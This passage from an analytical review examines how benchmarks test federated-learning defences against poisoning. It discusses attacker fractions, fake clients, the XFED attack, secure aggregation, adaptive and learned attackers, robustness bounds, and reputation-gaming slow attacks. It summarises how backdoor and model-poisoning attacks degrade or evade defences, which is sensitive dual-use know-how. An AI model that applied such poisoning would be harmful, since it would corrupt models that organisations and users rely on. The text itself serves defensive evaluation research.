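Sampling few clients per round also protected the model. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of the population malicious, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. Real systems may sample 5,000 clients per round, in which case about 39% of rounds include at least one attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that sampling more clients strengthens model poisoning against plain averaging, though it made no noticeable difference for the other combinations of attack and aggregation method they tested.

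Their figures have some smaller problems too:

- For FEMNIST, the introduction gives losses of 2 points from data poisoning and 10 from model poisoning, but the detailed results give about 5 and 2.
- For CIFAR-10, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so no fixed group of attackers could have that size.
- They call losses of 2 and 5 points very low. Earlier in the paper, they argue that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter commercially, because a rival could profit from it and the company might never notice.

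The results also don't extend to backdoors. The paper cites an attack in which a single client made an undefended model misclassify a chosen example every time.

Organisations are a separate case because a single compromised member in a group of 50 is already 2% of the participants. In simulations of 50 organisations, data poisoning had almost no effect. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test model poisoning in this setting because they consider it unrealistic. They argue that a bank or hospital has signed a contract and maintains its software professionally, and that an intruder would have to stay inside its systems throughout training. This is a reasonable argument that such attacks are unlikely, but it does not address how much damage one hacked hospital would do.

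### Ideal and practical conditions in TFLlib

Chen and colleagues came to a similar view of backdoors using their suite TFLlib. They ran up to six attacks per dataset under conditions they call "ideal" and "practical", with 1% to 10% of clients malicious and no defence.

Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. Under practical conditions, success depended much more on the task. On a set of hospital records, the edge-case attack still worked consistently, but model replacement, Neurotoxin and the distributed attack DBA did much worse. On shopping records, DBA did well with one fraction of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same fraction, which would have exposed the attack. Several attacks still succeeded often on CIFAR-10, film reviews and news stories. Adding malicious clients sometimes made an attack less successful.

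Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests overstate the danger, partly because these tests let attackers take part too often. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. According to the set-up, the two conditions differ only in the honest clients, which have IID data, equal computing power and reliable connections in the ideal condition but not in the practical one. The server seems to pick clients at random in both. The comparison therefore shows that attacks are less dependable when clients vary, but provides little evidence about the effect of weaker attackers.

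The work is also a preprint. It omits the results for untargeted attacks because they are incomplete, shows the backdoor results only as graphs, and doesn't report the triggers, the target labels or the share of poisoned data. For now, it is preliminary evidence about backdoors on undefended systems.

### How often does an attacker get a turn?

Chen and colleagues support their view with two calculations for a system of 100 clients, ten of which the server picks at random each round. In the first, they calculate how many clients an attacker must control to have at least four in a round with 99% probability. They get 71, which is correct if the server can pick the same client twice in one round. A real server picks ten different clients, so 69 are enough. The error is small and doesn't affect their point that an attacker can't rely on having four malicious clients in a round without controlling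 most of the clients.

The second calculation is more misleading. Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack that lasts five rounds at 0.001%, or $0.1^5$. That is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times in a row. An attacker who controls ten clients only needs the server to pick any one of them each time. The chance of that in a single round is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.67$$

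and the chance for five rounds in a row is $0.67^5$, or about 13%. This is more than 13,000 times their figure.

| Malicious clients out of 100 | At least one in a given round | At least one in each of five rounds | At least four in a given round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.001% | 0% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 67% | 13% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 90% | 61% | 11% |

An attacker can also wait for a run of rounds in which the server selects at least one malicious client each time. With ten malicious clients, the first run of five such rounds takes about 20 rounds to complete on average, and TFLlib trains for at least 500. Random selection makes attacks irregular, so a benchmark that puts a fixed number of attackers in every round overstates their strength. But even an attacker with a tenth of the clients will get many chances to attack for several rounds in a row. The simplest solution is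 to simulate the random selection and report how many malicious updates the server received.

### The case for the worst case

The best argument against the low limits is that the same budget buys an attacker a much larger share of a small system than of a large one. In an app with 10,000 users, 0.01% is a single phone, but an attacker with $50,000 could buy 2,000 phones at $25 each and make up a sixth of the resulting 12,000 users. A limit that seems sensible for Google's keyboard is therefore far too low for a start-up or a regional health app.

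Fake clients may be even cheaper. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) price them at $1 each in *Fake or Compromised?*, which shares an author, Houmansadr, with *Back to the Drawing Board*. They added fake clients to a system that had 3,400 honest clients and used norm clipping as its defence.

| Share of fake clients | Number | Cost | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 179 | $179 | 1.4 |
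| 10% | 378 | $378 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 850 | $850 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 1,458 | $1,458 | 17.0 |

If these prices are right, an attacker can afford to control 20% of a small system. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that a company with many fake accounts should improve its device checks before it deploys federated learning. This is good advice, but a benchmark also has to be useful to companies whose checks are imperfect.

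A second argument is that attackers improve. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that earlier attacks partly cancelled themselves out because the malicious updates pushed in different directions from round to round. Defences that withstood those attacks had therefore been tested against weakened attacks. A threshold based on the attacks known in 2022 could become outdated in the same way.

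*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) challenges the cost estimate. Most strong attacks need malicious clients to share information, which makes them expensive to run and easier to detect. The XFED attack needs no communication between malicious clients, because each infected phone uses only its own data and the shared models it receives. Malware could therefore spread and then carry out the attack unattended.

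They tested the attack on the Purchase dataset with 10,000 clients, of which 20% were malicious and 100 took part in each round. Accuracy without an attack was about 75%. The attack lowered accuracy by 71 percentage points with plain averaging, 40 with MultiKrum and 73 with SignGuard, but only 3 with FLTrust. With 5% malicious clients, it still lowered accuracy by 22 points with SignGuard.

Mouri and colleagues say these results contradict the view that plain averaging is enough for real systems. The two sets of experiments don't conflict, because the lowest malicious fraction in the XFED tests was 1%, a hundred times the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. XFED does give a reason to doubt that limit, because a large attack is easier to run when the malicious clients don't have to coordinate. But the attacker still has to get malware onto the phones and keep it hidden,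 and could still earn more from bank fraud.

The XFED tests have their own realism problem. Mouri and colleagues write that breaking into several well-protected organisations is extremely difficult, but most of their experiments simulate organisations and make a fifth of them malicious (20 out of 100 in one experiment).

Third, deciding how strong an attacker to assume requires an estimate of the damage as well as of the attacker's likely strength. Suppose a bank puts the chance of a serious attack at one in 1,000 per year and the damage at $500 million. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so a defence that costs less than that is worthwhile even if the bank never sees an attack. For a model that suggests emoji, the same chance of attack might not justify any defence.

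### What worst-case protection costs

The usual objection to worst-case testing is that it favours defences that do harm when there is no attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with no attack. Plain averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6%, the median 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum only 46.9%. Within the limits the researchers set on attackers, the worst attack lowered the undefended model's accuracy by 3.7 points. A company that faced only such attackers would lose more accuracy by using Bulyan than by using no defence, if it could keep the best version of its model.

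A ranking based on worst cases can also be wrong about which defense loses more accuracy under attack. When Shejwalkar and colleagues tested defenses on FEMNIST with 10% malicious clients, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than clipping, even though the trimmed mean has a mathematical guarantee and clipping had none at the time.

However, worst-case protection may be starting to need less computation. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a rule with strong bounds on how far attackers can shift the result, and a running time that grows only slightly faster than the amount of data. It reports that the rule neutralises many existing attacks and loses little accuracy when there is no attack. If independent tests confirm this, computing time will no longer be a good reason to ignore strong attackers.

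Neither side has enough evidence to set a single fraction of malicious clients for every benchmark. The low limits are based on expert judgement about very large apps, and the usual 20% seems to persist mainly because earlier papers used it.

### Can the server see individual updates?

A benchmark also has to make assumptions about the server. The most important is whether the server uses secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates that many defences need to inspect.

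*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes the common form of secure aggregation, in which each pair of clients agrees on a random number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have updates of 1.0, 1.1 and −16, and the third is malicious. The first and second agree on 30, which the first adds. The third and first agree on 40, which the third adds. The second and third agree on 19, which the second adds.

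| Client | Real update | Random numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +30 − 40 | −9.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | −30 + 19 | −9.9 |
| 3 (malicious) | −16.0 | +40 − 19 | 5.0 |
| Sum | −13.9 | 0 | −13.9 |

The random numbers cancel, so the server gets the correct sum, but it cannot tell from what it receives that client 3 is the attacker. It could reject the entire round if the sum looked strange, though it would then lose the honest updates too.

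*CQSA* (2026) points out that secure aggregation rules out FLTrust as well as Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. The problem is widespread because researchers usually design robust aggregation rules without considering privacy, as *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) observes.

Some defences also have to recognise a client when it returns in a later round. FLDetector, for example, can't run if the system makes clients anonymous.

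| Defence | Must see individual updates | Must hold clean data | Must recognise returning clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | No, if clients can prove that they clipped | No | No |
| Median, trimmed mean, Krum, MultiKrum | Yes | No | No |
| FoolsGold, FLDetector | Yes | No | Yes |
| FLTrust | Yes | Yes | No |

Clipping is the only defense left on a standard server with secure aggregation. Its good results therefore matter more, since a company that promises its users this kind of privacy may have no other option.

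Some defences split the work between two or more servers. *RAIN* (2026) describes an earlier scheme, FLOD, which has several servers jointly compare encrypted updates and can tolerate a malicious majority of clients. RAIN uses two servers and is meant to work even if clients are anonymous and add noise to their updates. Such schemes typically assume that the servers don't collude, so a benchmark should list them separately from defences that run on one server.

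What the server can see also affects which attacks make sense. Some backdoor attacks multiply the malicious update by a large factor and rely on secure aggregation to hide it. Chen and colleagues exclude such attacks because five of the nine industrial platforms they surveyed don't offer secure aggregation. But the other four do, so a benchmark should include scaled updates when it tests servers with secure aggregation.

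### Does the server have clean data?

FLTrust did best in the XFED tests, but it needs a small set of reliable examples on the server. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) criticises several other robust rules for making the same kind of assumption. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust wherever a company can collect such examples, though they too see a conflict with the principles of federated learning. A company could avoid that conflict by paying volunteers for examples, but the volunteers may not resemble its users.

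Mouri and colleagues measured how class imbalance in the data given to FLTrust affects its robustness. They gave it sets of Purchase data in which one class made up a growing share of the examples, and ran the XFED attack with 20% malicious clients.

| Share of the server's data from one class | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73.9% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 68.5% | 58.3% |
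| 90% | 60.2% | 43.1% |

Unbalanced data on the server lowered accuracy by almost 14 points before any attack, and the attack then did about twice as much damage. A test that gives the server a perfect sample therefore overstates how well FLTrust would work for most companies. A benchmark could include a biased sample as a standard condition.

### Reporting results for several attackers

A benchmark can accommodate both positions by defining several attackers, describing the server, and reporting a separate result for each combination. The sources above suggest five attackers to start with.

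| Attacker | Clients controlled | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoner | 0.1% of phones | Changes training data but can't see the model or alter the software |
| Phone hacker | 0.01% of phones | Writes updates and sees the shared model when the server picks one of the phones |
| Owner of fake clients | 5%, 10% and 20% of phones | Writes updates but has no genuine user data |
| Intruder in an organisation | One organisation | Writes an update in every round |
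| Worst case | The largest share the defence claims to tolerate | Knows the defence and sees all honest updates |

The benchmark can then test each attacker against four types of server, which differ in whether they use secure aggregation and whether they have clean data. That gives 20 combinations, though many defences can't run in some of them. The benchmark should record those cases as "cannot run", because a blank cell could look like a test nobody has run yet. A hospital network could then look up results for the intruder on a server without secure aggregation, and a keyboard company could look up results for the phone hacker on a server with it.

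Reporting results at several malicious fractions is more useful than reporting a pass or fail at one. In the tests with fake clients, clipping lost 1.4 points at a malicious fraction of 5% and 17 points at 30%. Readers can use these figures even if they disagree about which fraction is realistic.

Testing low fractions of malicious clients requires large simulations. At 0.01%, a system needs at least 10,000 clients to contain one attacker, but most experiments in this field use about 100. Only the two text tasks in BackFed have enough clients. At 0.01%, its Reddit task would have about eight malicious clients and its sentiment task about 66.

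## How can a benchmark test attacks that a defence was not built for?

A benchmark that publishes its list of attackers also gives developers something to build for. Real attackers don't have to follow the list. A defence's developers can misjudge the method of an attack, its strength or its goal:

- FoolsGold gives less weight to clients with suspiciously similar updates, so attackers whose updates differ use a method it wasn't built for.
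- A trimmed mean that removes 10% of the values at each end is set too low if 20% of the clients are malicious.
- A rule that protects overall accuracy may still let in a backdoor.

*Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes attacks by objective, method and configuration. The configuration includes details such as a backdoor's trigger and what the attacker knows.

### Why a public list goes out of date

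Most suites test defences against a fixed list of published attacks. Zhang and colleagues chose most of FLPoison's attacks and defences from highly cited papers, which is sensible for comparing well-known methods but leaves out attacks too new to have citations.

Tests of XFED, an attack whose malicious clients never communicate, show that a benchmark using only older attacks can greatly underestimate how much accuracy a defence may lose. Mouri and colleagues compared XFED on MNIST with six earlier attacks, with 20% of the clients malicious. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy for each defence, in percentage points. FLAME, one of the defences, clips long updates and discards those that point in an unusual direction.

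| Defence | Worst of the older attacks | Worst version of XFED |
|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 4.5 | 36.1 |
| FLTrust | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| MultiKrum | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Median | 14.3 | 13.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 21.3 | 15.2 |
| SignGuard | 25.2 | 81.2 |
| FLAME | 34.1 | 79.2 |

FoolsGold would have come first in a benchmark that used only the older attacks, but it lost 36 points under XFED. This is probably because FoolsGold detects the nearly identical updates that colluding attackers usually send, whereas each XFED client computes its own. XFED did no more damage to FLTrust, the median or the trimmed mean than the older attacks did. However, these results come from XFED's developers, and an independent team might have tuned the older attacks harder.

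Adding XFED to the list of attacks would help only until developers adapted their defences to it. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* describes this exchange between attackers and defenders as an arms race, but tests its own defence, FoundationFL, against 12 attacks.

Fixed lists of attacks are usually even less informative about how a defence copes with attackers of different strengths and goals, because most experiments use only one fraction of malicious clients and several suites cover only untargeted attacks or only backdoors. The lists are still useful as a first check, because a defence that fails against a well-known attack needs no further testing. This check is especially useful because many papers try only simple attacks.

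### Adaptive attacks

In an adaptive test, the tester studies the defence and then designs an attack against it. Fang and colleagues did this in 2019 for Krum, the trimmed mean and the median, three defences with mathematical guarantees. They also tested a filter that discards updates that increase the model's errors on data held by the server. One version of the filter worked well against the attack they designed for the trimmed mean but not against the one for Krum. A single adaptive attack is therefore not enough to test a defence that has several parts.

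Later defences were meant to withstand such attacks. In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked four of them: FLAME, FLDetector, centred clipping (a form of norm clipping) and MDAM, which smooths each client's updates over time and keeps the most tightly grouped ones. The framework solves an optimisation problem for each defence and doesn't train an attacker, although its title calls it learning-based.

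Yang and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that the malicious clients can work together. Only some versions of the attack use knowledge of the aggregation rule. Against FLDetector, the attackers knew neither the rule nor the honest clients' updates. Yang and colleagues report that the attack broke all four defences, and that even the versions without knowledge of the rule were highly effective.

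They also report that an earlier untargeted attack had failed completely against FLAME, MDAM and FLDetector, while their backdoors succeeded. The attacks differ in goal as well as method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tailoring helped. It does show that a defence can pass a test for one goal and fail one for another.

Testers can automate some of their work by training an attacker. Li, Li and colleagues do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and repeats those that earn a reward. The program trains in a simulation of the defence and learns to do damage over the whole run, while most hand-written attacks optimise for only the next round. In the researchers' tests, learned backdoor attackers got past several defences they had been trained against, including FLTrust combined with NeuroClip, a method for cleaning the finished model.

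Learned attackers are useful in a benchmark mainly because the same program can be trained against each new defence, so nobody has to devise a new attack. But an attacker that has had too little training may do badly even against a weak defence, which would make that defence look strong.

XFED, by contrast, uses no knowledge of the defence. This makes it easy to standardise, because the tester can run the same attack against every defence. However, it is weaker than a tailored attack in some cases. On MNIST, the attack by Fang and colleagues, which was designed against the trimmed mean, lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 21 points, compared with 15 for XFED. A benchmark that used only XFED would overrate the trimmed mean's robustness.

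Adaptive tests are particularly important for defences that rely on a secret. FoundationFL adds synthetic updates to the real ones before it applies the median or the trimmed mean. Its developers assume that attackers can see every client's update but not the synthetic ones, because the server creates those. But the synthetic updates are copies of one client's update, which the server selects by a published formula, so an attacker could probably calculate which update the server will copy. An adaptive test of FoundationFL should include an attacker who does this.

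### Held-out attacks

A test that needs fewer resources is to let developers tune their defence on some attacks and then score it on others. Machine-learning researchers similarly test a model on examples it wasn't trained on.

*Meta Stackelberg Game* contains one of the clearest examples. (In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.) The defence is itself a learning program that learns in a simulation how strongly to apply several standard defences, then keeps adjusting them for 50 to 100 rounds of real training. To build the simulation, the server needs 100 to 200 real data samples, which not every server can get.

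Li, Li and colleagues trained one version of this defence on four fixed attacks, then tested it against a learned attacker. This version adapted only slowly on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10. They trained another version against learned attackers and tested it on the attack by Fang and colleagues. It did almost as well as a version that had also been trained on that attack.

Training a defence against strong attacks therefore seems to prepare it for simpler ones, but training against simple attacks does not seem to prepare it for strong ones. The evidence is limited to two image datasets and comes from the defence's developers. If the pattern holds more generally, a benchmark should reserve its strongest attacks for testing, because a defence tuned on them would easily handle the weaker ones.

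The held-out attacks also have to differ enough from those used to develop the defence. Li, Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much a defence's performance can change under a new attack, and the limit is tighter if the new attack resembles those the defence was trained on. Sign flipping and inner product manipulation, for example, both send honest updates in reverse. Tuning on one and scoring on the other would be almost like testing on the same attack, so it would be better to hold out both.

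A benchmark could create a useful held-out test simply by changing a backdoor's trigger, because small details of an attack can matter as much as its method. In one experiment, the server was given the label that a backdoor attacker was targeting but not the trigger, so it trained on triggers it had generated itself. The real backdoor still succeeded almost 50% of the time at the end of training.

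An attack is no longer held out once developers have seen the results and adjusted their defence. Published attacks are also a weak test, because developers may have used them to build the defence even if the benchmark's rules forbade it.

### More attackers than expected

Many aggregation rules need an estimate of the number of malicious clients, and a rule that can handle one attacker may give no protection against two. Suppose five clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, −16 and −16, and a trimmed mean drops one value from each end. It removes 1.1 and one of the −16s, and the remaining values average −4.7. If both attackers sent −1,600 instead, the result would be about −533.

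Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that the error can be arbitrarily large if the estimate is too low. A high estimate is safer but has a cost. With $n$ clients, $f$ actual attackers and an estimate of $\hat f$, no rule built to tolerate $\hat f$ attackers can guarantee a squared error, relative to the variance of the honest updates, below

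$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

The table applies this formula to 100 clients, ten of them malicious.

| Attackers the rule is set for | Lowest error it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 5 | No guarantee |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.80 |

If a developer sets the rule for 40 attackers as a precaution, the worst-case limit is six times as high as it would be with the correct number. The harm to actual training may be much smaller. The median has no such setting, so the developer doesn't have to choose a number.

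Most experiments hide this problem by configuring the defence with the correct number of malicious clients. A benchmark could instead have developers choose the setting once, for example for 20% malicious clients, and then test the defence at 0%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The results at 0% and 10% would show how much performance the defence loses by assuming too many malicious clients. The results at 25% and 30% would show whether it gets gradually worse or collapses when there are more than it was set for.

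A benchmark needs to test a defence at several fractions of malicious clients, not only the highest, because more attackers don't always do more damage. In the XFED experiments, FoolsGold did badly with few malicious clients, better with more, and worse again at high fractions.

Li, Li and colleagues also tested their defence with several fractions of malicious clients. It was more accurate than both Krum and a combination of clipping and the median when 20%, 30% or 40% of the clients were malicious. But they had trained it on fractions from 5% to 50%, including those three, so this doesn't show how well it would work with a fraction it hadn't been trained on.

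*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the limit on how many malicious clients a rule can tolerate applies to the clients in each round, not to the whole population. Random client selection therefore makes even a cautious setting too low in some rounds. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten per round, a rule set for twice the actual fraction will still face too many attackers in about 6% of rounds.

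### Mixed attacks

Two groups of attackers may also be active at once, whether or not they know about each other. Li, Li and colleagues combined the untargeted attack by Fang and colleagues with DBA, the backdoor attack that splits its trigger between clients. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, followed by the backdoor's success rate, both in percent.

| Attack | FedAvg | FLTrust | FLTrust with NeuroClip | Learned defence |
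|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 / 10.0 | 71.4 / 10.7 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 70.5 / 10.0 |
| Fang and colleagues | 11.2 / 11.7 | 70.7 / 9.9 | 70.8 / 10.4 | 71.1 / 3.7 |
| DBA | 70.1 / 78.2 | 70.1 / 80.5 | 66.2 / 99.5 | 67.0 / 28.4 |
| Both | 11.2 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 76.2 | 60.3 / 84.2 | 69.3 / 21.4 |

With FedAvg, the backdoor's success rate falls from 78% to 18% when the untargeted attack is added. The rate falls because the model has become too poor to learn the backdoor, not because it is safer. Its accuracy is only 11%, about what it would get by guessing.

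FLTrust with NeuroClip loses 0.3 points of accuracy to the untargeted attack, 4.8 to DBA and 10.7 to both together, which is about twice the sum of the separate losses. Some of the extra damage may come from a larger number of attackers. By default, the untargeted attack had ten malicious clients out of 100 and DBA had 20, so the combined attack may have had 30. A benchmark should keep the total number of malicious clients the same, so that only the mix of attacks changes.

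Defences can also interfere with each other. Adding NeuroClip to FLTrust reduced a simpler backdoor's success rate from 100% to 11%, but made DBA more successful. A team that tested only the simpler backdoor would have recommended the combination.

The learned defence did best overall, and the backdoor was slightly less successful in the mixed attack than on its own. Attackers can evidently interfere with each other, so a mixed attack isn't necessarily the hardest test. This defence had also been trained on each attack separately, so only the combination was new.

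### What a proof can add

Experiments cover only the attacks that somebody runs. A mathematical guarantee can cover every possible method, as long as the number of attackers stays within a limit. The usual form is called $(f, \kappa)$-robustness. Suppose an aggregation rule $A$ receives updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and at most $f$ of them are malicious. The rule is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for every set $S$ of $n - f$ updates,

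$$\bigl\lVert A(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \bigr\rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{n-f} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the updates in $S$. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and that average. The right side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the updates in $S$. The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every set that might be the honest one. A smaller $\kappa$ is a stronger guarantee.

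For a trimmed mean with one attacker among five clients, the known bound on $\kappa$ is about 2.67. If the four honest updates are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, their average is 1.0 and their variance is 0.005. The output is then guaranteed to be within 0.12 of the honest average, whatever the fifth client sends.

The guarantee becomes much weaker if the honest clients have different data. Suppose their updates are −1, 1, 1 and 3. The average is still 1.0, but the variance is 2, and the output may now be up to 2.3 away from the average. It could be −1.3, which would move the model in the wrong direction, without breaking the guarantee. (The trimmed mean actually stays between 0.33 and 1.67 in this example, so the bound is pessimistic. But that range is also 20 times as wide as before.)

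Bareilles and colleagues define the robustness coefficient $\kappa^\star$ as the smallest $\kappa$ for which the inequality always holds, and prove upper and lower bounds on it for Krum and MultiKrum. No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.33 with 100 clients and 20 attackers. For the same numbers, their formulas give a coefficient between 1.6 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for MultiKrum if it averages 80 updates. MultiKrum's bounds are lower, but the ranges overlap, so the bounds don't establish which rule is more robust in this case.

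Such bounds can also be a poor guide to practical rankings. Chen, Zhang and Huang list upper bounds of 2.7 for the trimmed mean and 7.1 for the median, for the same numbers of clients and attackers. The trimmed mean has a better guarantee than the median or MultiKrum, but it lost the most accuracy of the three in the MNIST tests above. An upper bound only limits how bad a rule can be, and some bounds are much looser than others.

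Older guarantees were even harder to use than a numerical bound on $\kappa$, which at least includes the constant factor. They described only how the error shrinks as clients or data are added, so an error 100 times as large could satisfy the same guarantee. Fang and colleagues point out that their attacks greatly increased the models' errors without contradicting the proofs for the trimmed mean and the median.

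The guarantee offers little assurance against backdoors. It limits how far the combined update moves from the honest average, but a small change in the parameters may be enough to install a backdoor. It also helps to prove that the model will fit the honest clients' data well, but those data don't contain the trigger. Chen, Zhang and Huang therefore restrict their analysis to untargeted attacks. In experiments by Li, Li and colleagues, five malicious clients out of 100 installed a backdoor that succeeded 100% of the time against the trimmed mean, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

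A benchmark could report the best proven bound on $\kappa$ next to each defence's test results, along with the number of attackers the bound assumes. Readers could then see whether good results against untargeted attacks are supported by a proof or depend entirely on which attacks the testers tried.

### Can adaptive testing be standardised?

The main objection to adaptive tests is that their results depend on the tester's skill and effort. A skilled team may need only a week to break a defence that a less experienced team couldn't break in a year, and developers who test their own defence have little reason to try hard. Two defences with the same score might therefore not be equally robust, because one may have faced better attackers, and a benchmark should make such scores comparable.

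One answer is to require a minimum effort from every tester. ByzFL already does this on a small scale by automatically searching over attack strengths. Testers who use the same list of attacks and range of strengths run the same search, regardless of skill.

A shared benchmark could extend this idea by specifying how many attack strengths to try, which malicious fractions to include and how long a learned attacker may train. Testing 20 strengths in each of 500 rounds would add 10,000 runs of the aggregation rule. This takes little compute for a median on a small model but could take a lot for MultiKrum on a large one.

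A minimum effort can still miss a defence's real weakness. ByzFL's search measures only the damage in the current round, so it may not find the strength that does most harm by the end of training, and it never changes an attack's direction. In an example from González and colleagues, the trimmed mean did well against a tuned version of A Little Is Enough but much worse against two other attacks. Khan and colleagues broke FLDetector by having malicious clients send roughly the update it predicted, an attack that a search over the strengths of older attacks would probably not have found.

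A failure in such a test is therefore easier to interpret than a pass. Failure at the minimum effort is informative no matter who ran the test, because anyone can repeat the attack. A pass means only that this amount of searching found no successful attack, so a benchmark should publish the effort next to the score and let other teams submit stronger attacks.

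## How can a benchmark test threats that change during training?

Most published tests keep the attack the same throughout training. In *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference*, for example, the same 20% of clients are malicious for the whole run and attack from the first round. A real attacker could wait before attacking, stop for a while, or lose control of some clients and gain others. Honest clients also change during training.

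Four things can change during training:

- Which clients are malicious. A security update may clean one phone while malware infects another.
- How many of them attack in a given round. An attacker may control 20 clients but use them only occasionally.
- Which attack they use. They may first try to ruin the model and later plant a backdoor.
- What honest clients contribute. Shoppers buy different things in December, and the phones that charge at noon may belong to different people from those that charge at night.

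Raj and colleagues define robustness as either staying unaffected by a threat or recovering from it automatically. An attack that never stops can test only whether a system stays unaffected.

### Slow attacks

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum treat each round separately. An attacker can exploit this by pushing the model in the same direction every round, by an amount too small to notice in any one round.

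Suppose honest updates to one parameter vary randomly from round to round with a standard deviation of 1, and a malicious client adds 0.2 to every update. In a single round, the random variation hides the added 0.2. But after 100 rounds the additions total 20, while the random variation partly cancels out and typically adds up to only $\sqrt{100} = 10$.

| Rounds | Sum of the malicious pushes | Typical sum of the honest noise |
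|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 400 | 80 | 20 |

A server that adds up each client's deviations would have a fair chance of detecting the attacker after 100 rounds and a very good one after 400, whereas if it judged each round separately, its chance would never improve after the first. The push is a realistic size, since A Little Is Enough (ALIE) uses a slightly larger one when 10 of 50 clients are malicious.

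Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no rule without memory can avoid this problem. For any such rule, there is a training problem on which the model's expected loss stays above the lowest possible loss by at least

$$c\,\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\delta$ is the malicious fraction, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the honest updates, $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and $c$ is a constant. The number of rounds doesn't appear in the formula, so longer training doesn't remove the error.

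Their remedy is momentum. Each client sends a running average $m_t$ of its gradients instead of the latest gradient $g_t$:

$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\, m_{t-1}$$

The server then applies a robust rule to these averages. With $\beta = 0.99$, the average covers roughly the last 100 rounds. In the example above, the honest noise shrinks from 1 to about 0.07, but the push stays at 0.2 and is now larger than the noise. With $\beta = 0.9$, the average covers only about ten rounds and the noise is still about 0.23, enough to hide the push. An attacker who knows about the momentum can make the push smaller, but a smaller push does less damage.

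Karimireddy and colleagues tested momentum on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them malicious in most experiments. Momentum generally improved all five aggregation rules they tried. Centred clipping, which limits how far each client can pull the result away from the previous round's, did best in almost every case.

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) also suggests that memory helps against slow attacks. It describes a decentralised system that keeps a long-term reputation for each participant. Under the ALIE attack with 20% malicious participants, the system reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 58.4% for Krum. The two methods differ in more than memory, so the reputations may not account for the whole gap.

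### When memory helps the attacker

A defence with memory assumes that a client's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) points out that an attacker can therefore behave well to gain trust and attack later.

Suppose the server scores each client 1 for a good round and 0 for a bad one, and excludes clients whose average falls below 0.5. Even if the server recognises every bad update, a client that behaves for 500 rounds can attack for the next 500 without being excluded. *FL-Defender* (2022) describes a defence with a similar weakness, which adds up how closely each client's updates have matched the rest over all past rounds and ignores clients whose totals are in the lowest quarter. A client with a high total can attack until its total falls into that quarter.

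The server can instead give old scores less weight over time, for example by computing each new reputation as 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest score. The same client would then fall below 0.5 after seven bad rounds. But bad scores also lose weight quickly, which makes this method easy to exploit. A client that attacks in every third round would never fall below about 0.63, so it could continue indefinitely.

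*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) combines several measures of client behaviour into a reputation that rises and falls during training. Clients with a doubtful reputation lose influence gradually, and honest clients with temporary problems can regain it. The paper also introduces a test attack, Statistical Mimicry, which includes a small persistent drift and is therefore a good test of whether a defence detects slow attacks. It lists the settings for decay and recovery as a limitation of the method, and the example above shows why those settings matter.

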